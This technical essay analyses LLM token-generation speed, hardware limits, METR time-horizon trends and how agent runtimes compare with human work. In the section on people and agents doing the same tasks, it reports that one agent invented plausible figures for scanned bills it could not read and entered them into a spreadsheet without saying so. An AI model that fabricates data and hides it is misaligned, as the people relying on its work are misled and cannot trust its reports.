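In this formula, n is the number of exchanges per token, t is the delay between neighbouring chips, M is the size of the weights in bytes, and B is the memory bandwidth of one chip. Doubling the bandwidth makes the model only 26 per cent faster, because the operator already splits the work of reading the weights across many chips. Halving the delay makes it 59 per cent faster.

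The effect of model size follows from the same formula. In one well-known family of models, the number of layers, and with it n, grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters. The first factor contributes an exponent of 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6 and the second an exponent of 1/3, for a total of 1/2. So the time per token grows with the square root of model size, and a model four times as large runs at half the speed. This fits measurements of Google's PaLM models well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. Scaling up from the smallest version's time, the rule predicts 11 and 33 milliseconds for the other two.

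Some evidence also suggests that token speed grows with the cube root of memory bandwidth. Chips from the company Groq have up to 80 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, about 24 times as much as an H100. In 2024, Groq's service was only two to three times as fast as the fastest service on Nvidia chips, which is roughly in line with the cube root of 24, or 2.9. Erdil warns against giving such agreement too much weight, since his simple equation omits several effects that appear to offset one another. Still, he finds that each new generation of Nvidia GPUs, up to the H100, raised token speed at a fixed price by only about 25 per cent.

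Developers can also reduce the number of bytes a model reads per token. One way is to store each parameter less precisely. Erdil estimates that going from 16 bits to four raises the efficient speed of Llama 3 70B from 83 to 122 tokens per second and cuts the price by two thirds, though coarse rounding can make a model's answers worse. Another way is to build a mixture of experts, in which each token uses only a few of many blocks of weights. Erdil calculates that DeepSeek-V3 can reach 215 tokens per second, despite having far more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B, because it reads only a small share of its parameters for each token. Batching reduces this advantage, since different users' tokens need different blocks. If each token uses one block in 32, a batch of 32 users needs about 64 per cent of the blocks.

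### Estimates for present and future chips

Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025), in *LIMINAL*, used a similar set of equations to explore a wider range of hardware, from the memory in current GPUs to its successor and to memory stacked on top of the processor. On existing hardware, their estimates differ from measured speeds by 7.6 per cent on average. Sankaralingam, who is one of the four authors, gives these estimates for chips with current memory and a fast switch between them:

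| Model | Tokens per second on 8 chips | Tokens per second on 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B | 80 | 780 |
| Llama 3 70B | 381 | 2,100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 522 | 2,400 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 3,200 | 5,000 |

The speeds on 128 chips are many times higher than Erdil's maxima, mostly because Erdil assumes longer delays between chips. At 2,100 tokens per second, Llama 3 70B takes 476 microseconds per token, or about 6 for each of its 80 layers. Erdil allows 6.8 microseconds for a single exchange between chips, and each layer needs four exchanges. Sankaralingam's figures are for well-tuned systems, and his slides list delays shorter than today's as feasible. With the delays Erdil found in Nvidia's software, an operator could not reach these speeds on any number of chips.

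Sankaralingam estimates that faster memory alone would double or triple speeds, after which the delays would again account for most of the time. He thinks established technologies can reach about 5,000 tokens per second, but that reaching 50,000 or 100,000 would require new algorithms. Davies and colleagues likewise conclude that significantly exceeding 10,000 tokens per second will require "fundamental algorithmic advances" as well as better hardware. At 10,000 tokens per second, an 80-layer model that generates one token per pass has 1.25 microseconds for each layer.

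Chip designers are also developing hardware specifically for generating text. *RPU* (2026) proposes a chip with much higher memory bandwidth for reasoning models, and reports delays for Llama 3 405B up to 45 times shorter than on an H100 system of equal power. These results come from a simulation, since nobody has built the chip.

### Getting several tokens from one pass

Speculative decoding works because a model can check text much faster than it can write it. A small, fast model guesses the next few tokens one by one. The large model then processes all the guesses in a single pass, as it would a prompt, and computes the probability it assigns to each. The software goes through the guesses in order and accepts those that are likely enough. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and picks a replacement token using the large model's probabilities.

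Speculative decoding doesn't reduce the quality of the output, because its rules for accepting and replacing tokens produce exactly the same probabilities as the large model working alone. If the small model gave a token probability q and the large model gives it p, the software accepts the token with probability p/q, or always if p is larger than q. For example, if the small model gave a token 50 per cent and the large model gives it 40 per cent, the software accepts it four times in five. When the software rejects a token, it chooses the replacement from the tokens to which the small model gave a lower probability than the large model did.

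Erdil found acceptance rates of 70 to 90 per cent for speculative decoding with pairs of Llama models. If the acceptance rate is α and the small model drafts γ tokens at a time, each pass of the large model yields (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens on average. With five drafted tokens and an acceptance rate of 80 per cent, each pass yields 3.4 tokens. If the small model also takes a tenth as long per token as the large one, the pair generates text 2.2 times as fast as the large model alone. In Erdil's full calculation, speculative decoding raises speed at a given price by 66 per cent for Llama 3 70B and by about 100 per cent for Llama 3.1 405B.

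The extra arithmetic adds almost no time while the cores are idle, but batching uses the same spare capacity, so an operator can't get the full benefit of both. The gain also depends on the text. Routine code is easy to guess, but when only the large model can work out the next step, the guess is usually rejected and the whole pass yields one token.

Diffusion language models, described in the previous section, also get more than one token from each reading of the weights. If a model finishes a block of 256 tokens in 32 rounds, it reads its weights 32 times instead of 256. But each round involves arithmetic for the whole block, so the model does 8,192 token calculations instead of 256. Idle hardware serving one user has spare capacity for the extra arithmetic, but a busy service has little. Quality can also suffer, because a model that fills several positions in the same round chooses each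 token without knowing the others, and the tokens may not fit together. Using fewer rounds saves time but leaves less chance to fix these mismatches. Where each token depends on a long calculation in the tokens before it, the theorem by Liu and colleagues is a reason to doubt that a few rounds can do the same work.

### Keeping the weights next to the cores

The fastest commercial services don't use main memory. Cerebras, a chip company, makes processors the size of a whole silicon wafer, each with 44 GB of memory among the cores (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast*, on the company's website). The weights stay on the wafers, and the tokens pass through the layers from one wafer to the next. While one user's token is on the second wafer, the first can work on another user's.

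This takes a lot of silicon. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte per parameter, needs 23 wafers for the parameters alone, and users' texts take up more memory. Groq's chips hold only about 230 MB each, so the 70 GB model would need more than 300 of them, but it fits on one H100. OpenAI, which uses both kinds of hardware, wrote in *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex‑Spark* (2026) that GPUs still deliver "the most cost effective tokens for broad usage".

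### Services on offer

GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, released as a preview in February 2026, was OpenAI's first model on Cerebras hardware. OpenAI advertises more than 1,000 tokens per second. The model is fast partly because it is a smaller version of GPT-5.3-Codex, and it scores lower than the full model on coding benchmarks. By default, it makes only small edits and doesn't run tests unless the user asks.

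In August 2026, OpenAI began offering one of its large models at a similar speed, in a limited preview for selected customers. According to OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast generates up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. This is up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. OpenAI announced no price for Ultrafast.

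Anthropic sells a fast mode that it says generates tokens up to 2.5 times as fast from the same model, though the first token doesn't come any sooner (*Fast mode*). When it launched on Claude Opus 4.6, the mode cost up to six times the standard rate, or $150 per million output tokens for shorter prompts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed*. It now costs $40 per million on Claude Opus 5.5 and $80 on Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic recommends the mode for live debugging and other interactive work, and the standard speed for long autonomous tasks "where speed matters less".

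OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers* also promises up to 2.5 times the standard speed for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a steadier speed at peak demand. Vercel's *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* lists the fast version of OpenAI's flagship model at $100 per million output tokens. The fast versions of Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 all cost five times as much per output token as per input token. That fits Erdil's estimate that hardware does three to five times as much useful arithmetic per second when processing a prompt as when generating text.

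Independent measurements are scarcer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, publishes token speeds, and Er compares Ultrafast with some of them. She says Ultrafast is 11 times as fast as Claude Fable 5 and five times as fast as Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 68 and 150 tokens per second for those models. *Cerebras Runs Trillion-Parameter AI Model 7x Faster Than Any GPU Cloud* (2026), an article on a little-known website, reports that Artificial Analysis measured 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters. The next fastest provider, which used GPUs, reached about 146. If the report is accurate, it makes the claim of 750 tokens per second for Ultrafast credible but does not confirm it.

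| Service | Tokens per second | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | over 1,000 | seller's claim |
| Kimi K2.6 on Cerebras | 981 | independent test, reported second-hand |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 750 | seller's claim |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | about 150 | inferred from Er's comparison with independent data |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 68 | inferred from Er's comparison with independent data |
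| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | about 54 | inferred from the seller's claim |

### Writing five million tokens

A 500,000-line program contains roughly five million tokens, at ten tokens a line. A single model would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to write it at 50 tokens per second, and under two hours at 750 tokens per second. The output would cost $200 at $40 per million tokens, the price of Claude Opus 5.5 in fast mode.

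These times assume that the model writes the finished program straight through, without reasoning first or revising it afterwards. As an illustration, a model might instead write nine tokens of reasoning, abandoned drafts and corrections for every token in the final program, though the true number varies with the task and the model.

| Tokens per second | Finished text only | With nine other tokens for each one kept |
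|---|---|---|
| 50 | 28 hours | 11.6 days |
| 150 | 9.3 hours | 3.9 days |
| 750 | 1.9 hours | 18.5 hours |
| 10,000 | 8 minutes | 1.4 hours |

Even the longer times leave out compiling and testing. For a large program these can take hours, and a faster model does not shorten them. Whole tasks can also speed up less than token generation does. Er reports that office tasks in Cerebras's own trial finished 5.6 times as fast with Ultrafast, although OpenAI advertises up to 14 times the token speed. Five million tokens are also five times the one-million-token window of Anthropic's current models, so an agent would have to keep reopening files it wrote earlier. The times in the table also apply only if the work succeeds. If a design mistake is discovered after four million tokens, which take 22 hours to generate at 50 tokens per second, the agent may have to rewrite much of the program.

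## How long a chain of work an agent can sustain

If one wrong step spoils the result and the agent never recovers, an agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes a chain of 1,000 steps only 37 per cent of the time. The chance of getting n steps right in a row is pⁿ, where p is the reliability of each step, and 0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 0.37. Setting pⁿ to one half gives the length of chain that the agent completes half the time:

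n ≈ 0.69/(1 − p)

If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent reliability the figure is 693 steps, and at 99.99 per cent it is 6,931. Raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent therefore makes the chain ten times as long, so a small difference between models on a test of single steps can hide a large difference in how long a chain they can sustain.

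### Checking and repair

Agents recover from many mistakes by running tests and reading error messages. Suppose an agent gets one step in 1,000 wrong, a check catches nine in ten of those errors, and the agent redoes the step each time. One step in 10,000 then goes wrong unnoticed, and a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds 90 per cent of the time. An agent that gets only 95 per cent of steps right would almost never complete that chain without a check, but it would succeed 59 per cent of the time with a check that catches 99 per cent of its errors. These estimates assume that the check never rejects a correct step and that the agent can undo a wrong one, which it can't do after sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file.

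How soon the work is checked also matters. Suppose an agent has 1,000 steps to do and is 99 per cent reliable on each one. A test shows only whether anything has gone wrong since the previous test. If something has, the agent repeats every step since that previous test.

| Steps between tests | Average number of steps to finish |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,106 |
| 100 | 2,732 |
| 1,000 | about 23 million |

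The repeated steps lengthen the chain, so an unreliable agent takes longer as well as failing more often. An operator can avoid most of this delay by running several copies of each block at once and keeping one that passes. With ten copies of a 100-step block, at least one passes 99 per cent of the time. But the job still takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many copies run.

Some evidence suggests that agents have become better at recovering from failed actions. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model released a year later. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that hadn't worked in 12 runs, and o1 did so in two. But o1 gave up too early in 16 runs, compared with eight for GPT-4. The two sets aren't directly comparable, since o1 failed on harder tasks. METR's *Measuring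 AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the same research, concludes that agents often seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than carrying out single steps.

### How METR measures the time horizon

Nobody can count the steps in a typical software project in advance, so METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. The original study had 170 tasks. Sixty-six were single actions that take a person one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Most of the rest took between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task was to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task was to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times as fast.

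Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts by people, 2,529 hours in total, and estimated the times for 21 tasks that nobody had attempted. On the longer tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and only successes count towards the human time. If the people who failed would have needed longer, the human times for hard tasks are too short. The contractors' lack of background has the opposite effect, making the human times longer.

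Each agent attempted each task about eight times. METR's software scored every run as a success or a failure, using a threshold based on human performance where the task had a graded score. For each agent, METR then fitted a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0, to the logarithm of human time. The equation can be written as:

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h and β are parameters fitted separately for each agent. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. β determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is 80% when (t/h)^β is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β).

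For example, an agent with h at two hours and β at 0.8 would succeed on 64% of one-hour tasks and 25% of eight-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be 21 minutes. The curve uses the logarithm of task length because going from one hour to two should matter about as much as going from ten hours to 20.

An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours can have very different chances of success on different two-hour tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. METR found that it always completed about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. An operator who runs it again after a failure will therefore often get another failure.

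### Values up to November 2026

In January 2026, METR (2026) released a second version of the measure, Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks. The table gives its values for some leading models. The first four rows are from January, and the last two include a correction METR made in March.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
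| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The correction concerned regularisation, a part of the fitting procedure that discourages extreme values. It reduced the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a web page that tracks METR's data file. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 5.3 hours to 4.9. Both changes are small compared with the confidence intervals.

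The intervals widen towards the bottom of the table because the suite has few tasks that the newest models fail. To find the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks both shorter and longer than that length. The second version of the suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR timed people on only five of them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally and calls many of the human times for long tasks "guesstimated". *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) quotes Cotra's colleague David Rein as saying, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

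METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks. The figure of "at least 16 hours" for that model therefore reflects the limits of the suite as much as the model's ability.

METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the earlier suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports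 that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That figure is second-hand but plausible, because going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September, when OpenAI released Astra, would mean a doubling about every four months, close to the recent trend.

### How fast the horizon grows

Estimates of the doubling time differ mainly in the period they cover. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled every 207 days between 2019 and early 2025. In January 2026, METR published figures for several periods:

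| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 | Growth per year at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the new tasks. They lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. The 196-day figure for the whole period also relies on old estimates for the models before GPT-4, because METR didn't test them again.

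After the March correction, Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days since 2023, and Faisal reports 3.6 months, or about 110 days, for the November update. *METR Time Horizons* (2026), a commentary on the January figures, estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, which is also a doubling about every 110 days. It attributes the faster pace to rapid growth in reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, and predicts that the pace will slow once such training takes up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

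Forecasts depend heavily on the choice of trend. Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours would have to double 3.8 times to reach a working month, or about 167 hours. Counting from February 2026, that would take about 11 months at the fastest rate in the table and about two years at the slowest. Kwa and colleagues had projected that AI systems would reach a working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

### Testing a constant risk of failure

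The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for these curves in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that an agent has the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, however much it has already done. Its chance of success then halves with every additional T50 of human time, where T50 is the 50% horizon:

S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

This is the compounding error from the start of the section, measured in minutes instead of steps. Setting S to 0.8 gives t = 0.32 × T50, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon for every agent.

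METR's values are all lower. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are METR's, as reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). All three rows use the original tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-risk model | | | 0.32 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 based on its 50% horizon, more than three times the measured value. Kwa and colleagues found that earlier AI models had 80% horizons between a sixth and a quarter as long as their 50% horizons. The prediction was inexact for those models too, but it was furthest off for Claude Opus 4.5, the newest.

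The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, as GPT-5's mixed record on two-hour tasks shows. A constant risk of failure within each task can then still produce a low ratio overall. If an agent had a T50 of 16 hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half, its overall 50% horizon would be about three hours and its 80% horizon about 40 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks pull average success below 80% early on, while the easy ones slow its decline after that.

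Failures unrelated to length would have a similar effect. If faulty instructions or broken tools ruin one run in ten at every length, and Ord's model otherwise holds, the ratio falls to 0.20. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve, since some tasks labelled as long are really short and vice versa.

Repair may also play a part. An agent that has understood a project and built up a set of tests may be less likely to fail in its tenth hour than in its first. For this effect alone to produce a ratio of 0.09, the exponent t/T50 would have to be raised to the power of about 0.48. Quadrupling a task's length would then lower the success rate only about as much as doubling it does in Ord's model. METR's success rates are consistent with either this effect or a mixture of easy and hard tasks, and telling the two explanations apart would require repeated runs on many versions of the same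 task at different lengths.

The fitted curve may also be inaccurate for short tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take, and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. All the 80% horizons in the table fall inside this flat region, where a slight change in an agent's success rate could move its horizon by many minutes.

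The shape of the curve matters most to someone who needs high reliability. For Claude Opus 4.5, Ord's model implies a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a logistic curve through the two measured values implies about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It says measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and that a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

### Long chains of simple steps

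METR's longer tasks are usually also harder, so they can't show the effect of length alone. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues designed an experiment to isolate that effect. They gave each model a list of words, each paired with a number. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words, looked up their numbers and added them to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning.

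Nearly all the models got the first turn right. Without written reasoning, though, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the open models in the main test, had a wrong total in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. To find out why, the researchers edited the conversations so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more mistakes the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another, even though it had the information to answer correctly. Even with no mistakes in the history, accuracy fell somewhat as the conversation got longer.

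Larger models lasted for more turns, but their earlier mistakes still led to more mistakes. Models that reasoned before answering largely avoided this problem. They could also do many more additions in a single turn. GPT-5 did more than 1,000, and Claude 4 Sonnet did 432.

In this experiment, the risk of an error rises as the chain goes on. A rising risk would push the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon above Ord's 0.32. The ratios below 0.32 in METR's data must therefore have another cause, such as the mixture of easy and hard tasks, that is strong enough to outweigh any effect of rising risk.

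*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). Each call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the current position, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one, and returned a single move. The next call started with a fresh context, so the model never saw a long history of earlier mistakes.

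A single call went wrong about 0.22 per cent of the time, which would mean some 2,300 errors over the whole puzzle. The researchers therefore had the model vote. For each move, their software kept asking until one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p, and in the worst case all its wrong answers agree, the correct move wins with probability:

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

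This formula gives the following results for the full puzzle:

| Lead required (k) | Expected wrong moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,307 | practically none |
| 2 | 5.1 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 0.01 | 99% |

With k at 3, the model completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The software also threw out answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because these were a sign that the model had become confused.

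Voting made the chain reliable but didn't shorten it. The three or so calls for each move can run at the same time, but the calls for the next move have to wait for the result. At one second per round, the puzzle would take 12 days with three voters or with 3,000. In the terms of the first section, voting roughly triples the work and slightly lengthens the span, since some moves need an extra round. Finishing sooner would require a faster model or a different method. Changing the method would be easy here, because the position after any number of moves can be calculated directly from that number, so a million workers who knew the calculation could each write down one move at the same time.

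Voting also depends on the model usually being right. If it gives the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time at some step, a larger k makes that wrong answer more likely to win. The software must also detect when two answers agree, which is simple for a move in a puzzle but harder for programs, because two correct versions may have almost no lines in common.

In both experiments, people had already divided the task into steps that each needed only one short answer. Much of the difficulty of debugging or research is working out what the steps are, which neither experiment tested. The experiments do show that a language model can complete long chains of well-defined steps if something catches the errors early.

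### From METR's tasks to ordinary work

METR's tasks are unusually tidy, in that the instructions are complete, software scores the result, and a single mistake rarely has severe consequences. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as a changing environment or a limited resource. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, though they improved at a similar rate on both. METR has also found that agents do substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests.

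The choice of people to time matters as much as the choice of tasks. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and that almost nothing about wider effects can be inferred from the results. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took five to 18 times as long as METR's own staff to make a small set of real fixes to software the staff maintained. The agents' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times. At those ratios, a 12-hour horizon corresponds to between 40 minutes and two and a half hours for someone who knows the project.

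This is a serious objection to reading the horizon as a length of ordinary working time, but a weaker one to the growth rate. If all the human times are too long by the same factor, the doubling time stays the same and each milestone comes later. A factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, which would delay each milestone by about 14 months at one doubling every 131 days.

The horizon for software also does not apply to other work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but at very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. Even within a field, the time a task takes a human can be a poor guide to whether an agent will succeed. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well agents operate a computer, it only partly predicts success.

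Models are particularly weak at judgement. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the institute expects of its employees.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete its researchers' tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on those that would take four to eight. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates an 80% horizon of only 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for impossible requests and broken tools, and about nine minutes from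 similar data at Google. He finds that projections of METR's trend are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown far more slowly than the trend predicts.

OpenAI's estimates presumably reflect people who know the work, which would explain a factor of five to 18 of the gap in level. The remaining factor of roughly two to seven would come from messier tasks and from errors in the projection, which is not a METR measurement.

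Growth looks faster at a 50% success rate. Fitting METR's equation to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, not far from METR's trend. On the same curves, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 minutes to 16. These estimates are very uncertain because each curve is fitted to just two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the measured range. But the pattern resembles METR's results from o3 to Claude Opus 4.5, where the 50% horizon tripled and the 80% horizon rose by only seven minutes. Over those periods, agents became able to finish much longer tasks some of the time, but the length of task they could finish reliably grew much less.

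## How long agents take, and where the time goes

The speed ratio is human time divided by agent runtime, so it is eight if a person takes eight hours on a task and an agent takes one. METR says only that agents are typically several times faster than people, but other researchers have published measurements.

The speed ratio covers only the tasks that the agent completes, which can make agents look faster than they are in practice. Suppose ten tasks would each take a person eight hours. An agent finishes five of them in an hour each, and works on each of the others for six hours before failing. Its speed ratio is eight, but it took 35 hours to produce five results, or seven hours per result, and a person still has to do the other five tasks.

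The choice of average also affects the measured speedup. Suppose a person needs ten minutes for one task and ten hours for another, while an agent needs one minute and five hours. The agent is 10 times as fast on the first task and twice as fast on the second, for an average of 6. But the person needs 610 minutes for both tasks and the agent 301, so the agent is only about twice as fast overall. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows that the choice of average can even determine whether AI appears to save any time, and recommends comparing total times. This works better for long tasks, because a high ratio on short tasks saves few hours.

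### People and agents on the same tasks

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) timed people and agents on 16 computer tasks, such as checking attendance data, building a company web page and designing a logo. The researchers hired three freelancers for each task (48 runs) and ran four agents on all of them (64 runs). On the tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time, or were about 8.5 times as fast.

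The agents also took 96.4 per cent fewer actions, so their average action lasted about three times as long as a person's. This comparison is rough, because a person may type a short phrase in one action while an agent writes a whole file, but it fits METR's explanation that agents save time largely by needing fewer actions.

Counting the failed runs barely changes the time saved (88.6 per cent), so these agents seem to have failed about as quickly as they succeeded. But their success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 per cent lower than people's, and some of the failures were hard to notice. One agent that couldn't read a set of scanned bills made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet without mentioning it.

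The freelancers could use AI tools, and did in about a quarter of the runs. Those who used AI for single steps worked 24.3 per cent faster than those who used none. Those who handed over the whole task were 17.7 per cent slower, partly because they spent time checking and correcting the result. That slowdown is weak evidence, because only about three runs involved handing over the whole task, judging by the shares that Wang and colleagues report. The agents also date from 2025, and newer ones fail less often.

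### The cost of failed attempts

Suppose each attempt takes time t and succeeds with probability q, whatever happened before. The first attempt always takes place, the second with probability 1 − q, the third with probability (1 − q)², and so on. These add up to 1/q attempts on average. If somebody also spends time v checking each attempt, the expected time to a good result is:

(t + v)/q

For example, an agent that takes one hour on a task that takes a person eight hours is eight times as fast as the person when it succeeds. If it succeeds a quarter of the time and each attempt takes half an hour to check, a good result takes six hours on average, so the agent is only about 1.3 times as fast.

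The formula assumes that failures are random, but METR's results for GPT-5 showed that an agent may always fail on some tasks and always succeed on others. If q is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the rest, the mean is 5.6 attempts per task, because the hard tasks take ten attempts each on average. Using the average q of 0.5 would give only two. Where q is zero, retrying never works and a person has to take over.

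Failed attempts can also be long. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. The original mistake typically came 18 per cent of the way through a run, and the failure became visible after a further 67 per cent of the run, so most of the time went on work that built on an error. In 72 per cent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the end, but the agents rarely acted on it.

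Experts can take longer to check an agent's work than the agent took to do it. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test whose tasks come from 44 occupations and take an expert seven hours on average. Lijo notes that OpenAI's announcement said leading models could do the tasks "roughly 100x faster" than experts, while the paper gives a speedup of only 1.12 to 1.39 times for GPT-5 once an expert reviews the output and redoes what fails.

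Most of the difference comes from review, which took a mean of 109 minutes per output, more than a quarter of the time needed to do the task by hand. The lower figure is for an expert who tries the model once and does the task by hand if the output isn't good enough, and the higher figure is for one who keeps asking for new attempts. Both figures imply that about 39 per cent of GPT-5's outputs were good enough. The table applies the same calculation to higher acceptance rates, using Lijo's estimate that review alone limits the gain to 3.6 times and treating the model's runtime as zero.

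| Outputs good enough | Gain if the expert tries once | Gain if the expert keeps trying |
|---|---|---|
| 39% | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| 80% | 2.1 times | 2.9 times |
| 95% | 3.1 times | 3.4 times |
| 100% | 3.6 times | 3.6 times |

A better model therefore helps a great deal, up to a point. Beyond that, only quicker checking makes the whole process faster.

### Steps and seconds per step

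The best recent data on agents' runtimes comes from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks at a computer terminal. The tasks included speeding up a database, repairing a faulty analysis of climate data and reproducing a published experiment. Software scored the work every 30 minutes and whenever an agent claimed to have finished.

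About one run in six reached 95 per cent of the full score. The median successful run took 57 minutes, but 42 per cent took more than an hour and 21 per cent took more than two. A run that would have needed four hours to succeed counts as a failure because of the time limit, so the median would probably be higher without it. Nobody timed people on these tasks, so the results don't show how fast agents are relative to people.

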